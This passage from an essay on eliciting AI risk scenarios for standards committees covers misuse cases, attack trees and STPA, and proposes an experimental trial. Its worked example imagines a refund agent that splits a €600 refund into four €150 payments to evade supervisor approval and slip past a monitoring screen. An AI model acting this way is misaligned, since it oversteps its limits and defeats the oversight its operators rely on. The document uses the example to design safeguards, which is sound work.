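That is a large effect for such an easy change. However, the stories described harms, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read. Most participants also had technical backgrounds, and the two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms.

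Asking people about a specific situation may help them name risks, even without a story. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 960 people in the US about failures of generative AI in particular contexts. Respondents named a wide range of risks, although earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few.

Security engineers have more systematic methods. One is the misuse case, which describes an attack in much the same format as a use case, so a committee that already collects use cases would have little to learn in order to write them. In *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, Sindre and Opdahl (2005) add a hostile actor to each use case and draw an arrow to show which function the actor threatens. The engineer then adds a function that mitigates the threat and asks how someone might attack that function.

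An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, such as getting into someone's account. The engineer splits the goal into alternatives, any of which is enough (guess the password or steal it), and into steps that must all succeed (steal the password and intercept the code sent to the owner's phone). Sindre and Opdahl point out that misuse cases can show alternatives but have no explicit way to show steps that must all succeed.

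Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in two controlled experiments with students, who tended to find more threats with attack trees. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), Kárpáti, Redda and colleagues repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace and got the same result. They also found that misuse cases tended to bring out threats from earlier stages of development. A standards writer might prefer these earlier threats, even if there are fewer of them, because it is cheaper to change a design than a finished product.

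Both methods need an attacker, so they would probably miss an agent that goes wrong on its own. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from safety engineering, doesn't need one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out its four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
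3. Ask how each control action could become unsafe. For example, a stop command might never come, come too late or end too soon.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

In *E-LENS* (2025), a hazard is a state that could lead to a loss but has not yet done so. Using this definition, a committee could describe the early stages of a loss of control, such as the 2026 break-ins, without deciding whether anyone could still have stopped the agents.

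*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes two further points that matter for AI agents. Timing errors may be especially hard to deal with, because an AI system can act much faster than the person supervising it. A loss can also happen even when every component works properly.

Analysts can derive requirements from hazards by defining each hazard as a state the system must not enter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses this method to derive the rule that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The rule is sensible, but an auditor would still need a way to measure whether safeguards "match" a capability.

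The choice of people still matters in STPA because they list the losses in the first step. A team that lists only losses to the company can carry out the other three steps correctly without ever considering customers.

### One agent, three entries

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent that can pay refunds of up to €200 without approval. A supervisor approves larger refunds and can pause the agent. The shop rewards quick service, so its developers have trained the agent to close as many complaints as possible.

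| | Ordinary entry | Misuse entry | Loss-of-control entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives events | A customer with a faulty kettle | A fraudster with 300 accounts | The agent |
| Aim | Get her money back | Get refunds for goods he keeps | Close complaints |
| Access | Chat window | Chat window and photo upload | Order records and payment system |
| What happens | The agent checks the order and pays €40 | He finds a story and a photo that work, and uses them for €180 a time | To avoid waiting for approval of a €600 refund, the agent pays it as four refunds of €150, then does the same with others |
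| Requirement | Measure wrong decisions, and let customers appeal to a person | Limit total refunds across linked accounts | Enforce limits in the payment system, and make the pause button cancel queued payments |

The fraudster makes €54,000 without going over the €200 limit. Someone who had only the ordinary entry would probably think that limit was enough.

The loss-of-control entry comes from drawing the control structure. The supervisor controls the agent, and the agent controls the payments. The supervisor relies on a screen that shows only payments above €200, so she sees nothing unusual. When an accountant notices, the supervisor presses pause, which ends the agent's chats but not the payments it has already queued. Every part, including the screen and the pause button, has worked as designed.

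The same analysis can set a numerical limit. If the agent can make 20 payments a minute and the supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the shop could lose 20 × €200 × 15 = €60,000. If the shop can afford to lose only €3,000, the payment system must hold the agent to €200 a minute in total. A standard could generalise this by requiring that the most an agent can spend per minute, multiplied by the minutes people need to stop it, not exceed the loss the operator can bear. The cut-in rule for automated cars similarly uses a reaction time to help set its limit. The spending rule works because money is easy to count, and it would be much harder to apply to an agent that could leak medical records.

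The shop could be a misuser as well as the fraudster, for example by telling its agent to refuse valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain. The requirement would then be to keep a record of the agent's instructions and let an auditor check a sample of refusals. The shop is unlikely to submit that entry, and a security specialist working for the shop might not think of it, but a consumer organisation probably would. The payments engineer would probably be the first to think of queued payments. The form can require a misuse entry, but the people filling it in still have to know what to write.

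### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can produce such entries in seconds, and Rao and colleagues describe five tools that researchers have built for this. AHA! uses language models or online workers to produce short descriptions of possible harms. ExploreGen suggests uses for a technology and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act. Farsight shows developers news of related incidents while they build a prototype, and helps them explore harms and who might suffer them. CardGen uses papers and projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to fill in missing sections of model cards, including those on risks. RiskRAG combines ExploreGen with risks from existing model cards and the AI Incident Database.

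Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn 38 ideas for health products into structured use cases with seven parts: what the AI can do, who uses it, whom it affects, the setting, the benefit, the harm and how things could go wrong. Using a model would have helped with the ISO/IEC catalogue's form, because no field would be left blank out of embarrassment or lack of time.

But people still make the important choices. With AHA!, the user first describes the system and defines the potential risks. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), the researchers tell the model which type of harm each story must be about. RiskRAG takes some of its risks from model cards, which rarely cover misuse. Today's models are far more capable than those behind these tools and might well suggest cases of misuse and loss of control unprompted, but it would still be a mistake for a committee to ask only for "representative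 applications".

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) goes further and replaces the experts too, using simulated panels to write scenarios for energy policy. It does so partly because human panels are small and hand-picked, so their consensus may reflect only the majority view or group dynamics. The same criticism applies to standards committees. Simulated experts have no employer to influence their answers, but they also have no experience of dealing with a real attack. If the model comes from a company that has to comply with the standard, the committee should at least run the same request on models from several companies and compare the results.

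### A direct trial

None of these studies put participants on a real committee. Most participants worked alone for less than an hour, and nobody edited their ideas or voted against them. Some answered on behalf of others. The participants in *ECHO* (2025), a study of how people anticipate harm, were mostly students. They judged the harm to people in roles they didn't hold, and some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that involved no violence.

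The studies also mostly measure how many harms people name, or how varied those harms are, but what matters is whether the finished requirements would prevent harm. A longer list may not improve the requirements, because it can contain duplicates and trivial items, and a committee given 200 threats may deal with the easiest 20.

A trial could measure that. Organisers would recruit 40 panels of six people and have each panel spend two days writing requirements for the refund agent. Half the panels would consist only of company experts, and half would have three company experts and three independent participants. Within each half, the organisers would randomly assign panels either the current ISO/IEC form or one with compulsory entries on misuse and loss of control. Every panel could write at most 20 requirements, so none could do well just by writing more.

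Meanwhile, a separate team would prepare 30 test scenarios that the panels never see, including ordinary errors, misuse by outsiders and by the shop, and loss of control. Engineers who didn't know which panel had written each set of requirements would judge whether a system that met them would prevent or limit the harm in each scenario. They would also estimate the cost of compliance, because a panel could score perfectly by banning the agent. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* provides some precedent for having different groups work on the same material. In it, security experts and graduate students analysed the same case with a diagram that links an event's causes to its consequences.

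Forty panels could detect only a large effect. With 20 on each side of a comparison, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between panels. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would require about 128 panels, or 768 people, which is more than any standards body is likely to pay for.

SC 42 could run an easier test while it compiles the third edition of its catalogue, by randomly sending each contributor one of two forms. In the 2019 draft, 31% of entries listed a societal concern. About 30 contributors per form would be enough to detect a rise to two-thirds. The test would show only how the form affects the catalogue, but it would involve real contributors describing real products.

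The larger trial could also show whether the effect of independent participants depends on the form. If they improved the requirements only when the form asked for cases of misuse and loss of control, recruiting more of them without changing the form would waste their time. If they improved the requirements with either form, a committee could start by recruiting them. If neither the participants nor the form made any difference, the problem would probably lie in how committees turn cases into requirements.
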